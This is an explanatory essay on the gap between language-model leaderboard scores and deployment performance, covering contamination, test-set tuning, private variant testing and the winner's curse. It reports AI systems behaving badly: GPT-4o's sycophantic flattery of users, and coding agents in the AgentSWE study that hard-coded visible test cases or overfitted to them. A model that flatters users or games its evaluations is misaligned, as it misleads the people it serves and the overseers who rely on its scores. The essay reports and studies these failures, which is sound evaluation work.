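# How language models fail between leaderboard tests and deployment, and how the failures are classified

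## What does a leaderboard score claim, and where can the claim fail?

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to answer text with text. Developers, buyers and researchers compare language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few thousand exam questions scored by the percentage of right answers. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by benchmark score. Deployment is the use of a model by real users, inside a product with its own prompts, tools and limits. A model can score high and still do badly in deployment for several separate reasons, which call for different tests.

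OpenAI described one such case in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT ran on. The update had done well on the company's offline evaluations, which are sets of test tasks in areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It had also done well in an A/B test, in which a company gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and released it. Two days after the rollout ended, it was clear to the company that the new model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. The company had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process. This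 account is the developer's own, written within a week of the events, and it gives no scores.

A leaderboard score depends on the harness, the code and settings that present tasks to a model and read its answers, as well as on the model itself. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), which draws on three years of maintaining a popular harness, compared two common ways of putting the same school science questions to a model. Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, scored 50% with one format and 72% with the other. Falcon-7B, another model of that period, scored higher with the format that gave Mistral its lower score. Newer models may be less sensitive to the format, but their scores still describe the model and harness together.

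The grader is whatever turns an output into a score. For multiple-choice questions it can be an answer key, and for code it can be a set of unit tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. Open-ended answers are harder to grade because the same correct answer can be worded in many ways, and Biderman and colleagues point out that the best automatic tools for recognising equivalent wordings are the same models being evaluated. Evaluators therefore use human graders or a judge model, a language model that scores or labels outputs. Either may use a rubric, a written list of criteria. A rubric that included flattery might have revealed the fault in GPT-4o. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT are also a grader, and OpenAI suspects that they favour agreeable answers.

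### The tested model and the deployed system

A reader of a public leaderboard knows less about what was tested than OpenAI knew about its internal tests. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a leaderboard where visitors see answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. The rating belonged to a different version from the one released. LMArena wrote in a statement, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The launch text, which Willison also reproduces, did mention "an experimental chat version", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised entries.

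LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the answers from the version first ranked as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena ranked the downloadable version, it placed below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Anyone who read the first ranking and downloaded the model therefore got a different version from the one ranked. Both rankings come from the same leaderboard, so the drop is not evidence of how well either version served people in deployment.

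A milder form of the same substitution occurs in nearly every deployment. Strictly speaking, a model is a trained network with fixed internal values. Users interact with a deployed system, which combines the model with a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation), decoding settings (which control how the model picks its words), and any tools, memory and filters the product adds. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, defines the evaluated system by its model version, system prompt, decoding settings and tool permissions. The survey is about safety tests, but the same definition applies to any score. When OpenAI repaired GPT-4o, it rewrote the system prompt late on the Sunday to reduce the harm quickly, and started to restore the older model only on the Monday. For some hours, users therefore had the faulty model inside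 a different system.

### From a score to value in use

Choosing a model from a leaderboard involves several steps of reasoning, and each step needs its own evidence. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, make this argument about automated judgments of people, using the example of a hiring system that forecasts how long employees stay in a job. An employer reads a low forecast as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the applicant. Even if the forecast is accurate, it does not establish that the system has measured diligence, let alone that rejection is the right response. They distinguish construct validity (whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure) from external validity (whether the evidence also applies to the people, times and settings of actual use).

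The buyer of a language model makes comparable leaps. The buyer assumes that a model that did well on the public questions will do well on new questions of the same kind, and therefore on the requests that the buyer's own users send. The buyer also assumes that users will approve of the model's answers because the grader does. If we write these steps as quantities, we can ask how much is lost at each one. The figures in this table are invented, on a scale from 0 to 100.

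| Quantity | Meaning | Invented figure |
|---|---|---|
| S | score on the public items | 84 |
| R_P(s) | expected score on fresh items from the same source P, under grader s | 79 |
| R_Q(s) | expected score on deployment inputs Q, under the same grader | 68 |
| R_Q(u) | expected value u that users would assign to the outputs on Q | 57 |

The buyer has S and wants R_Q(u). The distance between them splits as follows:

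S − R_Q(u) = [S − R_P(s)] + [R_P(s) − R_Q(s)] + [R_Q(s) − R_Q(u)]

With the invented figures, the left side is 84 − 57 = 27, and the right side is (84 − 79) + (79 − 68) + (68 − 57) = 5 + 11 + 11 = 27. The two sides are equal because each middle quantity is added once and subtracted once. The identity therefore holds for any four numbers. It is arithmetic, not an established result about language models, and it doesn't show that the terms have separate causes inside a model. Ulurmak and Kurban propose a different decomposition with six contributors, including optimisation pressure, measurement noise and distribution shift. They present it as a working hypothesis, not a theorem.

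S − R_P(s) is overfitting to the test, the amount by which the score on the public items exceeds the score on fresh items of the same kind. Some of this difference can be luck. On a benchmark of 200 questions, a model whose true rate is 84% will score between about 79% and 89% in nineteen out of twenty runs, each with freshly drawn questions, so chance alone could account for the 5 points in the example. With 10,000 questions, this range shrinks to less than a point on either side.

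The term R_P(s) − R_Q(s) is shift fragility, the loss of performance when the inputs or conditions differ from those of the test and the grader stays the same. Q has to cover conditions as well as inputs, so this term includes the effects of a changed system prompt, a missing tool, and a user who writes in half-sentences. The identity doesn't apply when the model itself is swapped, as with Maverick, because S and R_Q(u) would then describe two different models.

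The difference R_Q(s) − R_Q(u) is called rubric misalignment. The term applies to any grader, including answer keys and user votes, that scores outputs differently from how the people served would value them. The subtraction makes sense only if s and u share a scale, such as the percentage of answers the grader passes and the percentage users would find good enough. An LMArena rating of 1417 would have to be converted first. Calculating the difference also requires a measurement of u that is independent of the grader, because the grader's scores alone can't show how far they are from what users value.

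The people running a system sometimes know about such a difference and act on it. *MOSS* (2026) describes a tool that uses a judge model to detect failures in search and recommendation systems. Its engineers had two prompts for the judge. They deployed the one that did worse on the benchmark, by two standard measures of how well a classifier separates good cases from bad, because it was better for raising useful alerts.

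The GPT-4o episode shows how hard it can be to estimate the terms after a failure. OpenAI suspects that thumbs-up votes reward agreeableness, which points to rubric misalignment. But it also writes that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that its offline tests were not broad or deep enough to catch the behaviour. That sounds like a gap between P and Q. Both may well have contributed, but OpenAI has published nothing about the episode that would let anyone measure how much either did.

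### An ancestor in image recognition

The first two terms have a precedent from before chatbots. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether a decade of competition on the same test images had produced programs that were good at those images and little else. They rebuilt the test sets of two image-classification benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could, with the same picture sources and labelling instructions. The new sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They then ran old and new classifiers on both the original and rebuilt test sets.

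"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" splits the change in error rate between the old and new test sets into an adaptivity gap, a distribution gap and a generalization gap. The adaptivity gap is the difference between a classifier's error on the old test images and its error on the population they were drawn from, and tuning against the test widens it. The distribution gap is the difference between the classifier's error on that population and its error on the slightly different population that the new images were drawn from. The generalization gap comes from random variation in which new images were sampled. The adaptivity gap corresponds to overfitting to the test and the distribution gap to shift fragility, with the signs reversed because the paper counts errors and a leaderboard counts successes. Rubric misalignment has no counterpart because the paper uses the same measure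 of accuracy throughout.

When classifiers were tested on new images, their accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best classifier went from 83% to 72%. The samples were large enough to rule out chance. The ranking hardly changed, and newer classifiers increased their lead over older ones. Each point of progress on the old ImageNet test went with about 1.1 points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 with about 1.7. This pattern points away from tuning, which most people at the time would have blamed for the drop. If years of tuning had inflated the scores, the latest classifiers should have had the most inflation, and their lead should have shrunk on new images.

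Recht and colleagues concluded that the distribution gap was the most likely cause of the drop, and they showed experimentally that a small change in how images are selected is enough to shift accuracy. For each candidate image, they knew what share of crowd workers had picked it as an example of its class. On a new test set that matched the original in these shares, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. On a set of the images workers had picked most often, drawn from the same pool and just as correctly labelled, it was 2.1 points higher. They left open the possibility that tuning had inflated every classifier's score by about the same amount, which would also fit the ranking and slopes they found.

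These are image classifiers from 2019 and earlier, and how much of a modern language model's score comes from fitting the test has to be measured separately. The method is more useful today than the numbers. Nobody can observe a classifier's error on a whole population, so separating the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap required comparing many classifiers. R_P(s) can't be observed either, and an evaluator can only estimate it from fresh items carefully made comparable.

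### Order and sign

The sizes of the terms depend on the order of the steps. The identity above changes the inputs first and the grader second. An evaluator could instead change the grader first, by measuring what users would think of the model's answers to fresh test items, R_P(u), and then move to deployment inputs. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that R_P(u) is 74. The change of grader then accounts for 79 − 74 = 5 points of the drop and the change of inputs for 74 − 57 = 17, where the earlier order gave 11 and 11. The total is 22 either way. Six points move from the grader to the inputs because, in this example, the grader differs more from users' opinion on real requests than on test items, and that extra loss comes from combining new inputs with an imperfect grader. Averaging the two orders would give 14 for the inputs and 8 for the grader, but that is also a convention. Changing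 the inputs first is practical because an evaluator can run an existing grader on recorded requests before asking any user what an answer was worth. Two studies that report "the share due to shift" are comparable only if they took the steps in the same order.

Any term can also be negative. A public test may contain unusually hard items, which puts S below R_P(s). Users may send easier requests than the benchmark's designers wrote, much as the most-picked images were easier than the original ImageNet test. A strict answer key may fail a correct answer for its wording when a user would have been content with it. A loss of 14 points from shifted inputs and a gain of 14 from an overly strict grader would leave a total gap of zero, and a buyer who saw only the total would think the benchmark had predicted everything correctly.

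Conversation is hard to fit into this scheme because users choose each request in light of the last answer. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows that two models in the same product can therefore face different distributions of inputs, with no single Q on which to compare them.

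## How much of a high score comes from fitting the test?

Overfitting to the test, the term S − R_P(s) in the identity, can arise in four ways. Copies of the test questions can get into a model's training data, which is called contamination. Developers can repeatedly tune a model or its prompt against the same questions and keep whatever scores best. A developer can have many variants of a model scored privately and publish only the highest score. Even if none of this happens, ranking models by noisy scores tends to put a lucky one at the top, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Keeping a benchmark's questions secret can keep them out of the training data, but it does not reduce the winner's curse.

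### Test questions in the training data

Contamination can happen by accident. If a benchmark's designers post its questions and answers on a public website, a company collecting web pages for training can collect them too. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists other routes: blog posts and solution write-ups that discuss the questions, training exercises that resemble the benchmark, and developers who include the test items on purpose. Training adjusts the model to make the text in its training data more probable. If a question and its answer occur together often enough in that data, the model can produce the answer without working it out.

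Finding a test question in a model's training data doesn't show how much it raised the model's score. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier experiments that separated memorization (storing an example) from exploitation (using it to score higher). Exploitation grew with model size and the number of repetitions. Developers try to filter out test questions, but *LeakScale* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrased and translated questions get past filters that look for matching strings and can still raise the score.

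Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, tested how well a model can score by memorization alone. They used HELM-lite, a public suite of ten tests covering subjects such as medicine, law, translation and mathematics. One of their models was a version of BART, an older language model, with 69 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts); leading models have many billions. After they trained it directly on the test sets of nine of the ten tests, it beat the best score on the May 2025 HELM-lite leaderboard on all nine. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, it scored 88.5%, against 80.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and on the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K it scored 98.0% against 95.6%. On the tenth test, OpenBookQA, which it had not been trained on, it scored 0%, while the best model on the leaderboard scored 97.2%.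 Guessing would have earned more on multiple-choice questions, so the model had probably not even learned to answer in the required form.

Hasan and colleagues deliberately built a worst case, as they acknowledge. Their result shows what a score can hide, but it doesn't estimate how much contamination inflates the scores of models that companies release.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of new problems designed to measure overfitting on GSM8K, and compared each model's accuracy on the two sets. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and several model families showed a drop at almost every size and version. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's own problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests that contamination is one cause. But the leading models of the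 time showed little or no drop, and even the families with the largest drops could solve many of the new problems.

This is reassuring about arithmetic in 2024, but less so about harder tests. A model that can really solve 95% of school problems can gain at most 5 points by memorizing answers to the rest, while one that can solve only 30% of a harder benchmark could gain up to 70.

A buyer comparing models may care less about how much their scores are inflated than about whether the inflation changes their ranking. If every model has memorized the same share of a test, all the scores rise together and the ranking stays the same. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested whether rankings change, using 47 public models and four benchmarks. They compared each model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy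 on paraphrases that ask for the same skill. A model that has memorized the published wording should do better on the original. Because some paraphrases are harder than the originals (on one benchmark, uncontaminated models lost about 21 points), they subtracted the loss of an uncontaminated version of Llama-2, an open model from 2023, from each model's loss.

The measure was checked on published results from models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Versions of Llama-2 trained on the original test questions gained 18.7 points on average by this measure, while two versions trained only on the legitimate training questions showed no gain. Ranking the public models by paraphrased instead of original questions barely changed their order. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.997, where 1 means identical, and no model moved by more than three places. The method can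 detect reordering, since one of the heavily contaminated models fell 17 places on the arithmetic benchmark when ranked by paraphrased questions.

The subtraction removes the effect of harder paraphrases, but it also removes any contamination that a public model shares with Llama-2. The evidence that contamination inflates scores therefore comes mainly from the deliberately contaminated models. The public-model results are evidence that few of those models were much more contaminated than the others. One exception was Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, which had an excess of 16.4 points on arithmetic, about the level at which the simulated rankings began to change noticeably. The public models are also old, from Llama-3's generation or earlier.

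### Tuning against the same questions

Tuning can inflate a score even if no test question enters the training data. Suppose a developer tries thirty prompts on the same 200 questions and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score reflects both how good the prompt is and how well it happens to suit those questions, so the chosen prompt tends to be both good and lucky. If the developer then tries thirty variations on that prompt and again keeps the best, the chance fit to those questions can increase.

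*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how tuning can inflate a reported score. After tuning, a developer can report the score of the configuration that happened to do best on the test questions. Users of the product need to know how well a configuration chosen through that much tuning performs on fresh data, and the reported score tends to overstate this.

How much higher depends on the kind of tuning. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect for hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that control how training proceeds. They trained 36,000 models on two small recognition tasks and three language tasks. In each run they drew thirty random settings, trained a model with each, and chose a winner twice: once by accuracy on the test set, and once by accuracy on a validation set, a separate set of examples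 that exists for tuning. They then compared the two winners on the test set:

Δ_AO = A(λ*_test, D_test) − A(λ*_val, D_test)

Here A(λ, D) is the accuracy on data D of a model trained with settings λ. The settings with the highest accuracy on the test set are λ*_test, and those with the highest accuracy on the validation set are λ*_val. The difference cannot be negative, because none of the thirty has a higher test accuracy than λ*_test.

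Choosing settings by the test set gave a real advantage on every benchmark, but usually a small one. The advantage was zero in 41% and 48% of runs on the two recognition tasks, nearly always because both methods picked the same settings. This happened in 13% of runs on a paraphrase-detection task. In 20 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the average advantage was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The ranking of models barely changed when developers tuned them all the same way, but a model tuned on the test set has an unfair edge over one that wasn't.

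This fits with what Recht and colleagues found for image classifiers, whose ranking hardly changed on new images after years of competition on the old ones. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) collects explanations for why heavily reused benchmarks stay useful for longer than worst-case theory predicts. One, from earlier work by Arora and Zhang, depends on how much information an expert who has never seen any results on the test would need to rebuild a model. If a few sentences are enough, the model can't reflect many accidental details of the test questions.

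Fregonara and colleagues worked with models of at most 142 million parameters and with settings drawn at random. A developer who reads the failed cases and rewrites the system around them learns far more from the test than which setting scored best. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies benchmarks that score several criteria and let developers weight them as they like. It proves that the test set needed for reliable reuse grows with the number of criteria, exponentially over part of the range. With many criteria, the required size grows like √k, where k is the number of submissions. Controlled attacks on four language-model benchmarks confirmed the weakness, but it is still unknown how often ordinary development has the same effect.

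### A builder with two examples

A coding agent is a program in which a language model writes, runs and revises software on its own, so it can react to every failed case. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents. In each of ten Creation tasks, the builder received two visible cases and a written requirement, such as one for a system that translates scientific PDFs. It could test its work on the visible cases and received scores and feedback. The evaluators then froze the finished agent and ran it on six hidden cases, and a judge model scored the results against a rubric derived from the requirement.

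Five builders each attempted all ten tasks, and their 50 agents averaged 11.2 out of 100 on the hidden cases. Eleven of the agents scored at least 90 on the visible cases at the end of development but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. One of the eleven had the two visible cases hard-coded.

The study's design doesn't support attributing the whole drop from 90 to 9.9 to overfitting. The hidden cases deliberately test clauses of the requirement that the visible cases leave out. A builder that never implemented those clauses would have failed the hidden cases even if it had paid no special attention to the visible ones. In the identity's terms, the two visible cases and the six hidden ones are not samples from the same source P. Wang and colleagues also traced 270 hidden-case runs and found that 157 failed a basic validity check, nearly all because the program stopped with an error or ran out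 of time. Finally, a score on two cases is very noisy, so a group of runs picked for scoring at least 90 will include some that were lucky.

The five Optimization tasks in the same benchmark allow a cleaner comparison because their visible and hidden cases come from one pool. In each task, the builder starts with a working agent and tries to raise its score on an existing benchmark. The evaluators selected the version with the best visible score, which gained 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the hidden ones. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from fitting the visible cases, through the builder's design choices, luck in the selection, or both. Luck could account for a substantial part, since the five tasks have only 110 visible cases in total, about 22 each.

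Wang and colleagues also looked at what the builders had written, using AI agents to label the failures and then reviewing the labels themselves. In 14 of the 25 Optimization runs, the builder had fitted its agent to the visible cases. On a benchmark called PinchBench, one builder sorted tasks by keyword and sent them to ready-made instructions for the categories it had seen. Its score rose 59.4 points on the visible cases and fell 15.1 on the hidden ones.

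Removing the visible cases lowered scores. In a small follow-up on PDF translation, with three runs per condition, builders averaged 0 with no visible cases, 34.3 with two and 33.2 with four. On a slide presentation task, the averages were 4.2, 33.5 and 15.2. The examples evidently helped the builders understand what the customer wanted, but also gave them something to overfit to.

### Publishing the best of many variants

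Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 variants of its models anonymously on LMArena, the leaderboard where Maverick first ranked so high. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted these variants by collecting random comparisons from the site between January and March 2025. They found ten private variants from Google in the same period and none from academic laboratories. The paper discloses that many of the researchers, including the lead author, worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. It later appeared at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, with the count of 27 still in its abstract.

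LMArena turns visitors' votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns each language model a skill number, and the difference between two numbers determines how likely one is to win a vote against the other. Because the number of votes is limited, the estimated skill is always a little too high or too low. If a provider tests N variants and publishes the best, the published estimate is

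β̂_best = max{β̂_1, β̂_2, …, β̂_N}

where β̂_k is the estimated skill of variant k. The expected value of this maximum is higher than that of a single submission whenever the estimates vary, and it rises with N. This holds even if all N variants are the same model.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

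LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' summary reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants. LMArena objects that this figure depends on how widely the researchers chose to spread the simulated scores, not on data from the real leaderboard. The objection has some merit, since the body of the paper gives about 50 points for 20 variants. LMArena itself estimates a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which disappears as new votes come in. It also points out that the ratings of the two identical copies have overlapping margins of error. This is true, but it doesn't refute the argument, because two copies of one model should differ only by chance, and a provider who can choose between them can still publish the higher score.

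In an earlier reply, the operator said it publishes only the score of the model that a provider releases. Willison was disappointed because the reply didn't address the possibility of a provider testing dozens of models and disclosing only the best.

The two sides are partly discussing different gains in score. Private testing lets a provider pick a variant that scored well by luck, which fresh votes after the release correct. It also lets a provider pick the variant that LMArena's visitors actually prefer, and that advantage lasts. LMArena considers this a service because it helps providers find their best model. It helps others only as far as visitors vote for what users value in deployment, and a mismatch between the two is rubric misalignment. The long answers and emoticons of the first Maverick entry may have produced a gain of this second kind.

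Since then, LMArena has stated in its September 2025 policy that every provider may test several unreleased variants. It marks a score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes correct for luck in choosing the top-scoring variant. Singh and colleagues had also asked LMArena to publish the scores of all private variants and to limit how many a provider can test, for example to three at a time. The policy includes neither measure, so outsiders still can't see how many variants a top score was chosen from.

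### The winner's curse

Choosing the best of many scores overstates the winner's ability, even when readers make the choice by looking at the top row of a public leaderboard. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary models that take a 500-task benchmark, one with a true success rate of 50.0% and the other with 50.5%. Over 3,000 simulated contests, the winner's score averaged 51.5%, but its true rate averaged only 50.3%. That overstatement of 1.2 points is more than twice the real difference between the models, and the worse model won 43% of the time.

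No individual score in this example is biased. If we fix our attention on one of the models before the contest, its score will be too high as often as too low. The bias appears when we sort, because a model with a lucky draw of tasks is more likely to end up first. The same happens further down the list, where sorting tends to push up the scores near the top and push down those near the bottom among models of equal ability. Xu and colleagues define the rank-induced bias at position k as

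b_N(k) = E[τ̂(π̂(k)) − τ(π̂(k))]

N is the number of tasks, and π̂(k) is the model ranked at position k. τ̂ is a model's score on these N tasks, and τ is its true average over all tasks of the same kind. E is the average over many imagined benchmarks, each with N freshly drawn tasks. The winner's curse is b_N(1).

Nobody knows τ, so the bias has to be estimated from the leaderboard itself. Xu and colleagues use a bootstrap, a method that treats the available tasks as if they were the whole population and draws new samples from them:

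1. Draw m tasks at random from the N, where m is smaller than N and the same task may come up more than once.
2. Score and rank all models on these m tasks.
3. Take the model now at position k and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the sample.
4. Repeat this B times, average the differences, and multiply by √(m/N).

As a formula:

b̂_N(k) = √(m/N) · (1/B) · Σ_b [τ̂_b(π̂_b(k)) − τ̂(π̂_b(k))]

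The subscript b marks the scores and ranks in sample b. The multiplication in the last step is necessary because scores on fewer tasks are noisier, which makes the bias larger. Drawing fewer than N tasks helps with near-ties. When two models are equally good, the small difference between their published scores is luck, but the bootstrap treats it as a difference in ability. In smaller samples, the noise is large enough to outweigh such differences. For 500 tasks, Xu and colleagues draw 5,000 samples of 268 tasks each.

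The main example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repair tasks. Early in 2026 it had 173 entries, each a language model together with the agent software around it. Two entries shared the lead at 79.2%. The correction lowers that score by 0.90 points, to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the correction.

The same samples indicate how firm the ranking is. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of them, and the third-place entry in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues compute a range of plausible positions for each entry that covers at least 80% of the samples. They group entries whose ranges all share a position into a tier, and the top tier has 13 entries.

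Across 14 benchmarks, the adjustment for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. In 12 of them, several entries shared the leading tier. A selection, with scores in per cent:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Adjusted | Entries in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 | 13 |
| WildBench v2 (requests from real users) | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 | 2 |
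| AlpacaEval 2 (instruction following) | 805 | 208 | 77.83 | 77.29 | 3 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 65.93 | 5 |
| LiveBench (instruction following) | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 19 |

The two benchmarks with only 50 tasks have the largest adjustments. If the models at the top are equally good, the bias for first place is approximately δ/√N, where δ depends on how many such models there are and how much their results vary. To keep it below a chosen limit ε, a benchmark therefore needs a number of tasks of the order

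N ≳ (δ/ε)²

Halving the bias takes four times as many tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, an adjustment of 0.90 points with 500 tasks corresponds to a δ of about 20 points. Reducing the bias to 0.3 points would take roughly 4,500 tasks.

Xu and colleagues tested the correction by ranking models on one half of each benchmark and rescoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the first-place score from 2.38 to 0.73 points, but it isn't exact. In their robustness checks, the adjustment for SWE-bench Verified was 1.12 to 1.20 points instead of 0.90. When one model is far ahead of the rest, there is hardly any winner's curse to correct, but the method still lowers the top score slightly.

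The bootstrap also corrects only for luck in which tasks the benchmark contains. Inflation from contamination or tuning remains in the adjusted score, as do the effects of faults in the benchmark's own tests, which OpenAI has criticized in audits of SWE-bench. Private variants are a particular problem because the bootstrap can only re-rank the entries in its data, which don't include 26 unpublished variants.

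### Familiarity with a kind of test

Training can prepare a model well for a test without including any of the test's questions. A model trained on thousands of multiple-choice science questions will do better on a new set of them than an equally able model trained on few. New questions don't reveal this advantage, because they have the same form as the ones in the training data. In the identity, the advantage raises S and R_P(s) together, and a buyer notices it only when users ask for a different kind of task.

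Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove the advantage by giving every model the same preparation. They took 61 open models and 24 benchmarks that come with training questions separate from the test. Before each test, they fine-tuned every model, which means they briefly continued its training, on that benchmark's training questions. Then they ranked the models on each benchmark and compared the rankings.

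The measure of agreement is Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.52 without the extra training and 0.76 with it. Leaving ties aside, two benchmarks agreed on the order of about 76% of model pairs without the training and 88% with it. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, had been an outlier, but its average tau rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

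A good part of the disagreement between benchmarks seems to come from differences in preparation. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that when a model leads on one science test and trails on another, in many cases this is because it had more training for the first test, not because it has a particular mix of strengths. They also found evidence against the idea that fine-tuning produces the agreement artificially by making models alike. For base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, a basic measure of how well a model predicts text, taken before any fine-tuning, forecast how well it would do afterwards.

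Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures containing different shares of LMArena data, then tested it on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts in the style of the LMArena leaderboard. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replies that the result doesn't apply to its leaderboard because ArenaHard uses a judge model instead of human voters.

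Zhang and colleagues' study covers models with at most 14 billion parameters and uses mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. Better agreement between such benchmarks also doesn't prove that any of them predicts performance in deployment. A buyer who plans to fine-tune a model on company data should probably prefer a ranking made after all the models have had the same preparation. A buyer who will use the model as it comes needs to know how it performs without that preparation, and the model's familiarity with the test is a real advantage to that buyer as long as users' requests resemble the test.

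## What happens when the inputs or the setup change?

The term R_P(s) − R_Q(s), shift fragility, covers every difference between the test and deployment except the grader. These differences need separate treatment because a drop in score can mean different things. If a model solves a problem and then fails a rewording with the same right answer, either it can't do the task reliably or it had memorized the original. If the question stays the same and the harness changes, the drop may have nothing to do with ability, since the new code may have cut off or misread the answer. If the subject or the users change, the new questions may simply be harder, and interpreting the drop requires knowing how other models or people do on them.

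### Rewording a problem

The best-known early test of this kind is GSM-Symbolic (2024). Its researchers turned 100 GSM8K school arithmetic problems into templates and generated new versions from them. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) recounts the test's most striking result, that adding a single clause that only seemed relevant lowered accuracy by up to 65% among the models of the time.

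Golsefid altered the same 100 problems in seven ways, at up to five levels of severity. Six don't change the correct answer: paraphrasing, adding spelling mistakes, changing the layout, inserting irrelevant sentences, padding the problem with unnecessary detail, and adding instructions that conflict with the task. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, so the model should decline or point out what is wrong. A language model wrote the variants, and automatic checks rejected about a fifth of them, leaving 4,473 tests. Golsefid tested four models on them: OpenAI's o4-mini and gpt-4o-mini, Google's gemini-2.5-flash, and phi4-mini, a small open model from Microsoft.

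Accuracy here is the average correctness over a set of tests. Stability is the same average, except that a test counts for more if its text differs more from the original:

Stability = Σ c_i·m_i / Σ m_i

The correctness of answer i, from 0 to 1, is c_i. The magnitude m_i is 1 minus the character-level similarity of the two texts. If a model answers a variant with magnitude 0.1 correctly and fails one with magnitude 0.4, its accuracy is 50%, but its stability, which weights each answer by magnitude, is 0.1/0.5, or 20%.

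The collapse point is the lowest level at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its own accuracy on the original problems:

CP = min{k : acc(L_k) < 0.80 · acc(L_0)}

L_0 stands for the original problems and L_k for the variants at level k. Since o4-mini solved 98% of the originals, it counts as collapsing at the first level where it solves fewer than 78.4%. The threshold is relative to each model's score on the originals, so a low score alone doesn't count as collapse.

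| Alteration (stability) | o4-mini | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy on originals) | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Paraphrase | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Layout | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Padding | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Conflicting instructions | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

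The first five alterations hardly affected the two stronger models and caused neither to collapse. Irrelevant sentences, a weakness that GSM-Symbolic had made widely known, caused only gpt-4o-mini to collapse, and it did so at the lowest level. Spelling mistakes caused only phi4-mini to collapse.

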